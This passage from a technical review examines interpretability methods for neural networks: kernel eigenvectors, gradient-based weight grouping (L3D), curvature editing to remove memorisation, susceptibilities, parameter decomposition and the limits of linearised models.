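The runs with higher accuracy on new pairs also had larger overlaps, as a share of the maximum. This fits Lin's suggestion that the less accurate runs had not finished training, though four runs are too few to establish it. The eigenvalues in these runs generally had no sharp gaps to show how many eigenvectors to compare. Lin used the known number of frequencies to decide, but someone who didn't already know the algorithm would have had to guess.

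### What a layerwise kernel locates

It is tempting to conclude from the table that the answer waves sit in the unembedding weights, but layerwise kernels don't support that reading. Because each slope is an entering signal times a sensitivity, the kernel for a single position in the text is a product of two comparisons:

```
layer kernel(x, x′)  =  (signals entering on x) · (signals entering on x′)
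                        ×  (sensitivities on x) · (sensitivities on x′)
```

For the unembedding, the sensitivity is the same on every input, so the kernel only compares the internal states that enter the matrix. Its eigenvectors match the principal components of those states, the directions in which they vary most, except that principal component analysis first subtracts the average. Similarly, the kernel for the MLP output matrix in this one-layer network compares the hidden neurons' activations and multiplies the result by a constant. For both matrices, the kernel provides no information beyond what an analysis of the activations provides with much less compute.

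A layerwise kernel therefore mostly shows which features arrive at a layer. The MLP input weights help turn input waves into answer waves, but the leading eigenvectors of their kernel contain only input waves. The answer waves first appear in the kernel of the MLP output matrix, which receives the hidden neurons' activations. This is consistent with the hidden neurons producing the answer waves, but it locates the features in the signals passing through the network rather than in particular weights.

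### Grammar in a language model

Lin's last experiment uses Gemma-3-270M, a language model from Google with 270 million weights. The dataset contains 1,024 short passages, or windows, from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each window has labels for the grammar of the word that follows it. The 14 labels are eight parts of speech, such as noun and verb, and six finer properties, such as past tense and plural.

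Lin used Lanczos iteration to approximate the top 25 eigenvectors of each layer's kernel, then scored how well each one separates the windows with a label from those without it. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a random window with the label ranks above a random window without it, so chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. Lin also scored the same number of principal components of the activations. The best kernel eigenvector outscored the best principal component on 13 of the 14 labels.

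In three further samples of windows, the kernel directions did better in 36 of 41 comparisons, though the average margin was only about 0.03. For some labels they were clearly better in every sample. On nouns, for example, they scored 0.96 to 0.97, against 0.90 to 0.93 for the principal components. For other labels the result varied between samples. The principal components did better on punctuation in two of the three.

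Choosing the best direction after seeing the scores inflates them. Gemma-3-270M has 18 layers, so there are 450 candidates for each label. If a label applies to only 30 windows, the minimum Lin allowed for the finer properties, the best of 450 unrelated directions would score about 0.66 by chance. Most of the reported scores are far higher. The principal components benefit from the same selection, so it affects the size of the scores more than the comparison with them. Results for rare labels are still unreliable. The margin for infinitives was 0.09 in one sample and 0.01 in the next, and the third sample had too few infinitives to include.

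Principal components are also a weak baseline, because they depend only on how much the activations vary, whether or not the variation affects the output. The kernel includes the output's sensitivities, and the labels describe the word the model is trained to predict, so we would expect the kernel to do better even if its eigenvectors were not the model's features. Principal components weighted by the same sensitivities would be a more informative comparison, as would a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe activations with a few active features at a time.

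A direction that detected only the last word of the window would also score well on nouns, without representing grammar. This simpler explanation needs to be ruled out because nouns often follow "the" or "her" in these stories, and most of the noun windows that Lin prints end in one of those words.

Lin did not intervene on the model. Removing a noun direction from the activations and checking whether the model gets worse at predicting nouns but not other words would test whether the model uses that direction. A small change to the weights along an eigenvector's weight direction wouldn't show this, because it produces that eigenvector's pattern whatever the pattern means.

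### Sparse features in an earlier version

An earlier version of Lin's paper also tested a toy model of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has hidden neurons. The network is trained to reconstruct 50 features, most of them zero on any one input, after compressing them into a smaller hidden layer. The eigenvalues of its flattened kernel dropped twice, first at about the number of features the network could reconstruct and again at the total number of features.

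The eigenvectors also matched individual features, but only after Lin rescaled the Jacobian by a power of the importance the training loss gave each feature. Lin tried several powers. The theory doesn't determine which one to use, so choosing one when the features are already known weakens the result. The features are also the input coordinates, and the kernel's formula includes the inner product of the inputs, so an untrained network might match some of them too.

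### Image and materials networks

Researchers had studied kernel eigenvectors in image networks before Lin. In *What can the neural tangent kernel tell us about adversarial robustness?* (2022), Tsilivis and Kempe split kernel regression's prediction into one piece per eigenvector and called each piece a feature. In another 2022 paper, Loo and colleagues tracked the kernel during ordinary training and adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network.

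Two papers from 2026 explore the idea independently of Lin. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) studied shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. In one of their datasets, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water. They applied Tsilivis and Kempe's method to small convolutional networks and mapped which parts of an image affected each piece. The pieces with the largest eigenvalues depended on the background rather than the bird.

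Lim and colleagues then measured how well a label lines up with the leading eigenvectors in a larger network, ResNet-18. If g lists the label's value on each input, their measure is

```
alignment  =  gᵀ K g  /  ( ‖g‖² · ‖K‖ )
```

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. On bird photographs and on celebrity portraits, a shortcut label had higher alignment than the true label. Lim and colleagues had chosen the shortcut labels by hand after looking at the network's predictions, so the result connects the leading eigenvectors to what the network does, but not to an independently known feature.

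Their theory also supports the warning from modular addition. For a linear network with clustered data, they proved that the leading eigenvectors follow the largest clusters, regardless of the labels. A feature can therefore have a large eigenvalue simply because it is common in the data.

In *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels*, Kaplan, Kotliar and Sengupta (2026) used a network that takes only the proportions of a material's elements and predicts the temperature at which the material becomes superconducting. They computed K for 16,414 materials and found that two directions captured 92% of the variation in the kernel's feature space. When they sorted the materials into eight clusters along the leading directions, several clusters matched known families, such as the copper-based and iron-based superconductors.

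Copper-based superconductors all contain copper and oxygen, so a list of ingredients might be enough to group them. It is more surprising that CeCoIn₅ lies near YbRh₂Si₂, because they share no elements. Both belong to a class of metals whose electrons behave as if they were very heavy, a property the network had no information about. However, this is only one example among many possible pairs.

Kaplan and colleagues used the untrained kernel as a control. Kernel regression with the trained kernel had an average error of 2.24 kelvins, close to the network's own 2.11, whereas the untrained kernel had an error of 21.7. The control seems to have gone wrong, so this gap is probably weaker evidence of feature learning than it looks. The network's average prediction was 17.5 kelvins, so the true average can't be more than about 19.6, and predicting zero for every material would have given a smaller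 error than the untrained kernel did. A better-tuned control might still do worse than the trained kernel, but by a smaller margin.

### From data directions to groups of weights

Lin doesn't examine the weight directions that belong to the eigenvectors, but we can work out what they would look like from the Fourier solution for the MLP. Each neuron in that solution has one frequency, so it is natural to group the weights by their neuron's frequency.

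A wave in a + b leads to the group of neurons that share its frequency. Its weight direction is zero for every other neuron, because waves of different frequencies cancel when summed over all the pairs. A wave in a alone doesn't isolate a group, because its weight direction includes the first-layer weights of neurons at every frequency. For example, a weight from the number 7 affects only the inputs with a = 7, and the wave gives all those inputs the same score, so nothing cancels. An eigenvector can therefore match a feature perfectly and still correspond to weights spread over the whole network.

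The eigenvectors that the software returns are even less helpful, because the group for sums and differences mixes 56 waves. A typical eigenvector's weight direction therefore includes neurons at all 14 frequencies. Separating the waves requires a rotation like Lin's, which relied on knowing the task's symmetry.

Clustering the weights directly avoids this problem, because the entries of G don't depend on how the eigenvectors are mixed. But in the ideal solution, a score that compares the average coupling within groups to the average between them would miss the frequencies entirely for weights to the same output. The normalised coupling between two neurons' weights to the same output is 0.44 if the neurons have different frequencies, because squared signals are never negative. If they have the same frequency, the coupling depends on their phases, but its average is also 0.44. Subtracting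 each weight's average slope over the inputs would remove the couplings between frequencies and leave most of those within a frequency, so the groups would become visible for these weights.

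## What have researchers found by grouping weights by their gradients?

Published experiments rarely cluster individual weights with G, as the PCCA+ proposal would. Most use similar derivatives to group something else, such as inputs, directions in weight space, hidden neurons or attention heads. Several also changed the network and measured the effect, unlike Lin's eigenvector experiments.

### Why a network might have separate parts

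Degeneracy, the freedom to change a network's weights without changing its outputs, gives one reason to expect separate parts. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues argued in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) that modular networks are likely to have more of this freedom. In the four-weight network, rescaling w1 against w2 leaves the outputs unchanged, and so does rescaling v1 against v2. The two paths don't interact, so making one change never rules out the other.

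Two weights can interact so that changing either one alone has no effect on the output, but changing both does. For example, if a network multiplies its input by u·v and both weights are 0, the product stays 0 unless both weights change.

Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, predicts that learning favours solutions whose weights can vary more while the loss stays low. If modular networks allow more of this variation, learning should favour them, other things being equal. This argument is heuristic and doesn't identify which weights form the modules. Gradient descent also may not favour the same solutions as a Bayesian learner.

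Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, extended the idea to subsets of the data. A network's weights can probably vary more freely on any small set of inputs, because many of them don't matter there. On input a, for example, v1 and v2 can take any values without affecting the output. Weights that matter on only a few inputs would then form a subnetwork that the network uses occasionally.

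### From clusters of examples to directions

Two papers from 2023 had already used per-example derivatives to look for parts. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud and colleagues clustered a language model's predictions by the similarity of their loss gradients. Their method groups inputs, putting two predictions together when similar changes to the weights would improve both. This is close to clustering with K, except that a loss gradient also scales each output's derivative by that output's error.

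Matena and Raffel took a Fisher matrix for each example and factored these matrices into shared pieces, combined in non-negative amounts. Chrisman and colleagues summarize the method in one sentence as computing principal directions of the per-example matrices. It therefore groups directions in weight space, and the amounts show which inputs use each direction. A single weight can contribute to many directions.

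Local Loss Landscape Decomposition, or L3D, is the method that Chrisman and colleagues developed next. It also learns directions, but from gradients. For each input x_i, it picks another input at random and uses the network's output on that input as a reference, y_r. It then computes how the weights would have to change to move the output on x_i towards or away from the reference:

```
g  =  gradient of D( f(x_i), y_r ) with respect to the weights
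g  ≈  V_out · TopK( V_in · g )
```

D measures how far apart two outputs are. V_in gives the gradient a score for each learned direction, TopK sets all but the largest scores to zero, and V_out rebuilds the gradient from the directions that remain. Training adjusts V_in and V_out to make the rebuilt gradient as close as possible to the original. The columns of V_out are the proposed subnetworks.

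Chrisman and colleagues also considered using a uniform output or the average output as the reference. They preferred a random example because it keeps the correlations between outputs that an average would blur. All three choices seemed to work in early prototypes.

A direction has one number for every weight, so storing hundreds of directions for a large model would take hundreds of times as much memory as the model itself. L3D saves memory by restricting each direction to low rank within every weight matrix. In the simplest case, rank one, a matrix's part of the direction is stored as one list of numbers for its inputs and one for its outputs, and each weight's number is the product of its input's number and its output's number.

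### How sparse reconstruction differs from cutting G

For the squared loss, g is J_iᵀ times the difference between the two outputs. L3D therefore uses the same derivatives as G, but it keeps the examples separate instead of summing over them. As a result, L3D can give different answers in two cases where G is the same.

The four-weight network has the gradients (1, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3, 1) on inputs a and b. With L3D limited to one direction per example, the best two directions are these gradients scaled to length one, and each matches one path. On inputs c and d, the gradients are (1, 2, 3, 1) and (1, 2, −3, −1), so the best directions each mix both paths. G has the same two blocks on c and d as on a and b, with every entry doubled.

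In this case the blocks describe the network better, but L3D works better when groups share weights. With the fifth weight u, which multiplies the whole output, the gradients on a and b become (1, 2, 0, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 3, 1, 3). L3D can learn both vectors, including u in each, whereas dividing the weights into separate blocks assigns u to only one. Soft memberships split u between the groups but don't record its separate slope in each.

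L3D instead looks for a small set of weight changes such that each example needs only a few of them. These changes may overlap, and the coupling between any two need not be zero.

### Toy models with known parts

Chrisman and colleagues tested L3D on four small networks in which they knew which parts to expect. Most input values are inactive on any one example. The error in the table is the length of the difference between the gradient and its reconstruction, divided by the length of the gradient.

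| Network | Expected parts | Directions learned | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces 5 numbers through 2 hidden neurons | One per number | 5, one per number | 19% |
| Computes 10 weighted sums of 10 numbers through 5 hidden neurons | One per input number | 10, one per input number | 6.4% |
| Computes weighted sums of 30 numbers that become active in groups of five | One per group | 6, one per group, plus 2 unused | Similar at ranks 1 and 5 |
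| Squares 5 numbers, using 4 hidden layers of 10 neurons | One per number | 5, one per number | 32% |

The first network is a toy model of superposition, like the one Lin tested. Its 19% error comes from interference between features that are active together. In the second network, the parts share weights, because every weight leading to an output helps compute the contributions of several inputs. Chrisman and colleagues estimated the coefficients the network had learned by multiplying the weights along each learned direction. The estimates correlated closely with the true values (r² = 0.92).

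In the third network, each part should have rank five because it handles five inputs. However, rank-one directions reconstructed the gradients nearly as well as rank-five ones. L3D found the groups, but a researcher couldn't have determined each part's rank from the results. Training often got stuck without the two spare directions.

The error on the squaring network was high because Chrisman and colleagues kept the largest 10% of the scores in every experiment. With five directions, that is an average of half a direction per example. When they allowed only three directions, L3D learned three of the five parts.

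These successes are less impressive than they look. Every expected part belongs to an input number or a group of input numbers, and sparse inputs alone make the gradients sparse in the right pattern. An untrained network might therefore match some of the expected parts, as with Lin's toy model. The recovered coefficients are better evidence because they depend on what the network learned.

### Moving along a learned direction

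The researchers then added a multiple of one direction to the weights and measured which outputs changed. In the superposition network, each direction mainly changed the output for its own number, and slightly changed the outputs for numbers whose stored representations overlapped with that number's. Moving the weights far enough along a direction switched the computation off entirely.

The squaring network is a harder test because its outputs depend on the weights in a more complicated way. Small and moderate moves again mostly affected the relevant output. Larger moves began to change the other outputs, although the relevant output still changed far more. Moving along two directions at once had roughly the same effects as moving along each separately.

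Chrisman and colleagues then applied L3D to one attention block of a language model with 8 million weights, trained on TinyStories. They learned 100 directions from 10,000 short texts, with an error of 40%, and listed the texts on which each direction had the most influence. One direction mostly affects the scores for "a" and "an", and its top texts all end in "Once upon". Another mostly affects the score for "you", and its top texts end in "Thank". A third affects two different completions: "head" after "shook his" and "other" after "each".

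In a block of MobileNetV3-Small, an image classification network, the error was lower (23%), but 40% of the directions were unused and many of the others were harder to interpret. Chrisman and colleagues describe these results as preliminary, and they did not change either model's weights along the directions they found. The lists of texts show that the directions respond to recognisable patterns, but not that each direction is a separate mechanism.

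### Removing directions of low curvature

Stronger evidence that directions in weight space matter in larger models comes from ranking directions by curvature instead of grouping them. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed many low-curvature directions from a language model and measured what it could still do.

When a model has memorised a passage, its loss on that passage rises steeply if its weights change in certain directions. These directions differ between passages, so each has low curvature on average across the data. A direction with a curvature of 1,000 on one example in a million and none on the rest has an average of 0.001, while a direction with a curvature of 1 on every example has an average of 1. Averaging therefore dilutes the memorised directions. Merullo and colleagues write that they largely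 cancel, but an example's contribution to the Fisher matrix is never negative along any direction.

They used OLMo-2, a family of language models with public training data, in its version with 7 billion weights. To approximate the Fisher matrix, they used the Kronecker factors from K-FAC, which they computed from about 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words). For a single weight matrix W, the procedure is:

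```
1. find the eigenvectors v_j and eigenvalues μ_j of the table of entering signals
2. find the eigenvectors u_i and eigenvalues λ_i of the table of sensitivities
3. give each pair (i, j) the curvature λ_i · μ_j
4. keep the pairs with the highest curvature until they hold 60% of the total
5. rebuild W from the kept pairs:   W′ = Σ (u_iᵀ W v_j) · u_i v_jᵀ
```

Each pair is a rank-one direction that generally involves every weight in the matrix. Merullo and colleagues edited only layers 23 to 25 of the model, and only the two matrices in each layer that feed the MLP's hidden neurons.

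After the edit, the share of memorised training passages that the model completed word for word fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. On a separate set of famous quotations, which played no part in choosing the edit, exact completions fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 19.0 to 22.8.

Other abilities fell by very different amounts:

| Ability | Accuracy after the edit, as a share of the original |
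|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The loss in mathematics seems to come from errors in calculation. On one word problem, the edited model set out the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. On a hard test, its mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at about 26%. Its accuracy on facts fell most for rare kinds of fact. It dropped by 78% for naming a company's chief executive but changed by only a few points for more common relations, such as a country's largest city.

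Merullo and colleagues found a similar pattern in a vision transformer, which processes an image as a series of patches. They trained it with random labels on 10% of the images, so it had to memorise them. The edit cut the share of random labels the model reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%, and raised its accuracy on the true labels of the same images from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

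A simpler edit, based on the singular value decomposition of the weight matrices and no gradients, did almost as well on the 7-billion-weight model, so it is less clear that curvature is the best way to choose what to remove. After the simpler edit, the model still recited 3.0% of the training passages and 17.5% of the quotations, with a slightly lower perplexity. Curvature had a clearer advantage in the 1-billion-weight version, where exact completions of quotations fell to 27.7%, compared with 39.6% for the simpler edit. In both cases, Merullo and colleagues needed memorised passages to decide which layers to edit.

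### Why the edit doesn't test blocks

Merullo and colleagues deleted low-curvature directions and then measured the model's abilities, which gave causal evidence that these directions contributed to recitation, arithmetic and recall of facts, and much less to logical reasoning. But they removed all the low-curvature directions in a matrix together, so the results don't show whether these directions form separate groups, such as one for arithmetic and another for recall.

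Selecting directions by curvature also fails to separate blocks. On inputs a and b, the first path of the four-weight network has eigenvalues 5 and 0, and the second has 10 and 0. Keeping the two directions with the highest curvature would therefore keep one direction from each path and delete the other. Such an edit could show that low-curvature directions matter, but it could not isolate a path.

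Researchers could test a block by removing only that block, as the Fruit of Preterition notes propose, and comparing the damage with that from removing other groups of the same size. Merullo and colleagues also offer another interpretation of their results, that directions few examples use might hold precise mechanisms for arithmetic instead of memorised answers. Both would have low average curvature.

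### What it means to function together

Even in a well-controlled removal experiment, researchers have to define a group, and different definitions give different groups. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, compared two families of definitions on the same networks. They trained 270 small networks to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, discarded 21 with poor accuracy, and clustered the 64 neurons in each hidden layer.

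Their upstream measures compare what drives two neurons. One is the covariance of the neurons' activities across images, and another is how similarly the two respond to small changes in the pixels. Their downstream measures compare what two neurons do to the rest of the network. One uses the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the neurons' activities, and another is

```
S  =  (1/K) · | Σ_k  J_kᵀ J_k |
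```

where K here is the number of images and J_k contains the slopes of the network's outputs on image k with respect to the activities of the hidden neurons. Apart from the averaging and the absolute value, this is G with neurons in place of weights. Lange and colleagues also normalised it in the same way as the normalised coupling.

Upstream and downstream measures agreed very little about which neurons belonged together, although the researchers had expected all the measures to give similar clusters. Measures within a family usually agreed. Each comparison used the same layer of the same network, so the disagreement came entirely from how the measures defined similarity.

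Lange and colleagues also analysed 500 untrained networks. Much of the agreement among the downstream measures was already present at random initialisation, while the agreement among the upstream measures appeared only with training. Training only slightly reduced the gap between the two families. Agreement between two downstream methods is therefore weak evidence that either has found learned structure.

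Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, increased the contrast between clusters more than any other setting the researchers tried. They had expected the opposite, because they thought dropout would spread functions over many neurons. Instead, it appears to make neurons within a cluster behave like copies of each other, perhaps so that the network still works when one is switched off. A redundant network can therefore have strong clusters without dividing its task into different functions, so stronger clusters are not necessarily better.

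These networks are small, and it is uncertain whether recognising digits has a modular solution. But the difference between the two families matters for G, because each weight's slope is the product of an upstream quantity, the signal entering the weight, and a downstream one, the output's sensitivity.

The weights entering two neurons can have zero coupling in G even when a person could reasonably say the neurons function together. For example, two neurons may be active on the same images of a 7, where one raises the score for 7 and the other lowers the score for 1. The weights entering them have zero coupling because they affect different outputs. Two other neurons may both raise the score for 7, one only on upright sevens and the other only on slanted ones. The weights entering these have zero coupling because the neurons are never active on the same image.

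"Function together" can therefore mean responding to the same inputs, having the same effect on the outputs, or being needed on the same inputs. The choice affected the result in Mayner's experiment, where grouping weights that were needed on the same inputs recovered known mechanisms better than grouping weights with similar gradients. A block in G fits a narrower definition, in which weights have similar effects on the same outputs for the same inputs.

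### Susceptibilities: grouping components by their response to data

Susceptibility analysis starts with parts of a model that a researcher has chosen, such as attention heads, and measures how each part responds to different kinds of text. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) used it in *Embryology of a Language Model* to follow a small transformer through training. The model has 3 million weights and two layers of eight attention heads each.

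A susceptibility relates a component C to a single prediction, namely that token y follows text x:

```
χ  =  − Cov( rise in the overall loss when only C changes ,
             loss on y after x  −  overall loss )
```

The covariance is over many random settings of the weights close to the trained ones, sampled so that a setting's probability falls exponentially as the overall loss rises. A negative value means that changes to C that hurt the model overall also tend to hurt this prediction, so C probably supports it. A positive value means that such changes tend to help this prediction, so C probably works against it. Because the method samples actual changes to the weights, it doesn't rely on first derivatives alone.

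The results form a table with one row per prediction and one column per head. Researchers can compare its rows to group predictions or its columns to group heads, just as they can compare the rows or columns of J. Wang and colleagues took the idea of grouping heads from biology, where researchers group genes whose activity rises and falls together and infer that they share a function.

In their pictures, which compare the rows, predictions of the same kind, such as numbers, ends of words and brackets, lay close together by the end of training. Repeated phrases separated from the rest while the model was developing its induction circuit, a known mechanism for continuing text that has appeared before. They also found an unexpected cluster of spaces and line breaks, which they call the spacing fin and attribute to a mechanism for counting them. Three other training runs with different random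 seeds gave similar pictures.

Grouping the heads is harder because they mostly respond alike. At the end of training, 95% of the variation lies along one direction, in which all the heads contribute for or against a prediction together. Any structure that distinguishes groups of heads must be in the remaining 5%. The repeated phrases separate along the second direction.

*Patterning* (2026) tested this second direction by giving training examples more or less weight according to their position along it, which made the induction circuit form earlier or later. Smaller experiments held back the spacing fin and produced a similar structure for brackets and other delimiters. These results show that the susceptibilities track something training can develop selectively, but not that the heads involved form a separate unit.

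The choice of components also limits what the method can find. With one column per head in the table, the method can't separate two mechanisms that share a head, or isolate a mechanism that uses a small part of several heads.

### Decomposing the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition doesn't require choosing components in advance. It looks for pieces that add up to the trained weights, with only a few needed for each input. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, keeps only the pieces with the highest attribution scores on each example. The later stochastic version uses rank-one pieces and trains a separate function to predict which ones an input needs. L3D also looks for directions of which only a few are active at a time, but it uses them to reconstruct gradients, so they don't have to add up to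 the network's weights.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, developed a third version, adversarial parameter decomposition, and applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. The method requires the output to stay nearly the same when any combination of the unneeded pieces is fully or partly removed. During training, it searches for the combinations that change the output most.

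A weaker requirement, that the output on an input stay the same when all the pieces not needed for it are deleted together, would allow decompositions that explain nothing about how the network works. For every training input, one could invent a piece that produces the right output by itself, then add one last piece to make the total equal the original weights. These pieces would meet the weaker requirement, but they would be only a lookup table, and leaving some of the unneeded pieces in place would usually ruin the output.

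The method produced about 10,000 pieces that were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position in a text. Many responded to recognisable patterns. Using only the needed pieces raised the model's loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the threshold for "needed". The original model performed about that well after 8 to 12% of its training.

The requirement held only partly. After 20 steps of searching for the most damaging deletions, the edited model's predictions differed moderately from the original's, by 0.83 on a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions. After 320 steps they differed by 40, so deleting some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces changes the predictions a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring perfect robustness would be too strict, because a thorough search can exploit random noise in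 unused parts of the network, but they expect that much better robustness is possible.

This approach and susceptibilities differ most in what they recover from attention layers. The pieces in these layers typically spanned several heads. For example, Bushnaq and colleagues found that attending to the previous token used pieces spread over different heads. A susceptibility for each whole head would describe that behaviour as a pattern across columns, without separating it from whatever else those heads compute. However, susceptibilities track a model through training in modest detail, and they don't depend on a learned decomposition being correct.

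Bushnaq and colleagues also edited a single piece by hand. It was active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)", and they redirected its effect so that the model completed emoticons as surprised faces. Unlike the curvature edit, this tests an individual piece. But they chose the task because a few pieces seemed to be used only for emoticons. The manual edit also disturbed the model's other predictions more than conventional fine-tuning did, which trained a small adjustment to the same matrix on 947 examples.

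Each piece belongs to a single weight matrix, so finding weights that function together across layers requires clustering the pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues cluster pieces that the model depends on at the same position in a text, but they rarely used the clusters because the individual pieces were already interpretable. Clustering by position can miss mechanisms that work across positions. In an induction head, the query piece may act at one word and the key piece at an earlier one, so the two would never act at the same position even though the head depends on both.

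## How well does a linearised model describe a trained network?

Most of the methods described so far use a network's slopes at one setting of its weights. In a linearised model, those slopes stay the same at every setting. Researchers have used linearised models and their kernels to support three claims that each need separate evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The kernel before training predicts what training will do | Regression with the initial kernel gives the outputs the network ends up with |
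| The kernel after training reproduces the network's outputs | Regression with the final kernel matches the network on new inputs |
| The kernel's structure reveals the mechanism | Changing what an eigenvector or block picks out has the predicted effect |

If the initial kernel predicted training perfectly because it never changed, its eigenvectors would reflect only the architecture, the inputs and the random starting weights, so they would not help explain what the network had learned. Lin's search for learned features can work only if the kernel has changed during training.

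Reproducing the outputs doesn't reveal the mechanism either. In the four-weight network, the kernel between any input x and input a is 5·x1, and between x and b it is 10·x2. Kernel regression that starts from zero therefore gives

```
f(x) = y_a · (5·x1)/5 + y_b · (10·x2)/10 = y_a·x1 + y_b·x2
```

where y_a and y_b are the outputs to be matched. This is exactly the network's function, but the 5 and the 10 have cancelled, so almost any other weights would have given the same answer. So would the kernel x·x′, which belongs to a network with one weight per coordinate and no hidden layer. A perfect match can't even show how many weights are in each path.

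### The error in a linearised model

Taylor's theorem gives the error exactly. For a single output and a change of weights δ = θ − θ₀,

```
f(x, θ) = f(x, θ₀) + J(x)·δ + R(x)
R(x)    = ½ · δᵀ H(x) δ
|R(x)| ≤ ½ · M · ‖δ‖²
```

H(x) is the matrix of the output's second derivatives with respect to the weights, evaluated at some point on the straight line from θ₀ to θ. M is the largest absolute value that any eigenvalue of this matrix reaches along the line. The formula requires a smooth network, so it holds for a ReLU network only if no neuron switches on or off along the line.

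The linearised model's error grows with the square of the distance the weights move. In the training step computed earlier, w1 rose from 2 to 2.1 and w2 from 1 to 1.2, so the error on input a was 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If both weights doubled instead, to 4 and 2, the output would be 8, but the linearised model would give 6.

When the expansion starts from the initial weights, δ is the total change in the weights over training. In *lazy* training the weights barely move, so the remainder stays small. *Deep learning* (2021), a survey of statistical theory, reports that the most complete results on how overparametrised networks generalise assume this linear regime. Those results explain much of the interest in the regime, but the assumption still has to be checked for each kind of network.

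When the expansion starts from the final weights, the remainder at those weights is zero, and the linearised model reproduces the network trivially. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, avoid this by dropping the network's outputs from the expansion and fitting the data again with the gradients alone. Whether that can work depends on the remainder for the journey back to the start. Writing J* for the slopes at the final weights θ* and R* for that remainder,

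```
f(x, θ*) = f(x, θ₀) + J*(x)·(θ* − θ₀) − R*(x)
```

If R* and the starting outputs are both small, the network is nearly a linear function of its final gradients, and regression might find that function.

A small R* is sufficient for this but not necessary. In a ReLU network with L layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by a positive constant c multiplies the output by c^L, so J*(x)·θ* equals L times the output. The output is therefore exactly linear in the final gradients, however far the weights have moved. The four-weight network has this property with L = 2. On input a, the dot product of the slopes (1, 2) and the weights (2, 1) is 4, which is twice the output. Success with a final kernel is therefore weak evidence that training was close to linear.

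### Tests of the initial kernel

The main tests of the initial kernel date from 2020 to 2022 and use image classifiers that are tiny by current standards. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, trained ResNet20 on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 image datasets for 200 epochs, or passes through the data. They measured the distance between the kernels K and K′ at two moments as

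```
distance = 1 − Tr(K K′ᵀ) / ( ‖K‖ · ‖K′‖ )
```

which is zero if one kernel is a multiple of the other. The kernel changed very quickly for two or three epochs and then at a slow, steady rate. The same happened in a run with a constant learning rate, so the slowdown wasn't just a result of the researchers lowering the rate.

Those early epochs also determined roughly where training would end. Fort and colleagues copied a partly trained network and trained the copies on different random batches. Copies made in the first epochs reached solutions separated by a region of high error, whereas later copies reached solutions that a straight line through weight space could join without the error rising.

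One experiment measured how much the linear approximation increases error by training the network normally up to a chosen epoch, linearising it there, and training only the linearised model from then on. Switching at epoch 3 or 4 instead of at the start cut the error by at least a factor of three. Switching somewhere between epochs 30 and 90 matched the error of 200 epochs of ordinary training.

This match is less impressive than it sounds, because the linearised model starts with all the accuracy the network has at the switch. Fort and colleagues also stopped the linearised training at the point with the lowest test error, which slightly favours the linearised model. The early failures are more informative because they show that large training steps can't be the only reason the initial kernel does badly. When the switch came in the first few epochs, the ordinary network beat the linearised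 model even at the lowest learning rate that still let the ordinary network converge.

Vyas and colleagues asked whether the initial kernel at least improves with more data as fast as the network does. They trained a small convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in a large set of synthetic images, then fitted a power law to the test error, with error proportional to n^(−β) for n training examples. The last column shows the large effects of small differences in β.

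| Model | β | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| The network | 0.307 | about 10 times |
| Its infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | about 26 times |
| Its own initial kernel | 0.185 | about 42 times |

The network kept its advantage when the learning rate varied within a practical range, when training used full-batch gradient descent, and when it ran without early stopping. At widths of 16 and 1,024 channels, β was 0.276 and 0.279 respectively, well above the value for the infinite-width limit.

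The network was set up so that it was guaranteed to approach the infinite-width limit as its width grew. With 4,000 training images, widening it first reduced the error and then increased it towards that of the infinite-width kernel. The increase was clearer on a second task, which used house-number images and widths of up to 4,096. On these tasks, moving closer to the lazy regime eventually made the network worse.

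On some tasks, linearised models are more accurate than the networks themselves. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2021) compares the two on CIFAR-10 images relabelled with the signs of the initial kernel's eigenvectors. Both found the labels harder to learn as the eigenvalue got smaller, but the linearised models were much more accurate than the networks.

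When random inputs had to be separated with a flat boundary, the order of difficulty was again the same for the initial kernel and the networks, and this time the networks did better. So the initial kernel can predict which of two tasks will be harder for a network without predicting how well the network will do on either.

The accuracy of the linear approximation also depends on the size of the dataset. On real image categories, the networks' advantage appeared mostly with larger training sets, where the weights also moved further from their starting point. The remainder explains this, because a small dataset can be fitted with a small δ, for which the linear approximation is good. Results from a few hundred examples therefore shouldn't be extended to networks trained on millions.

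### How fast does the kernel stop changing?

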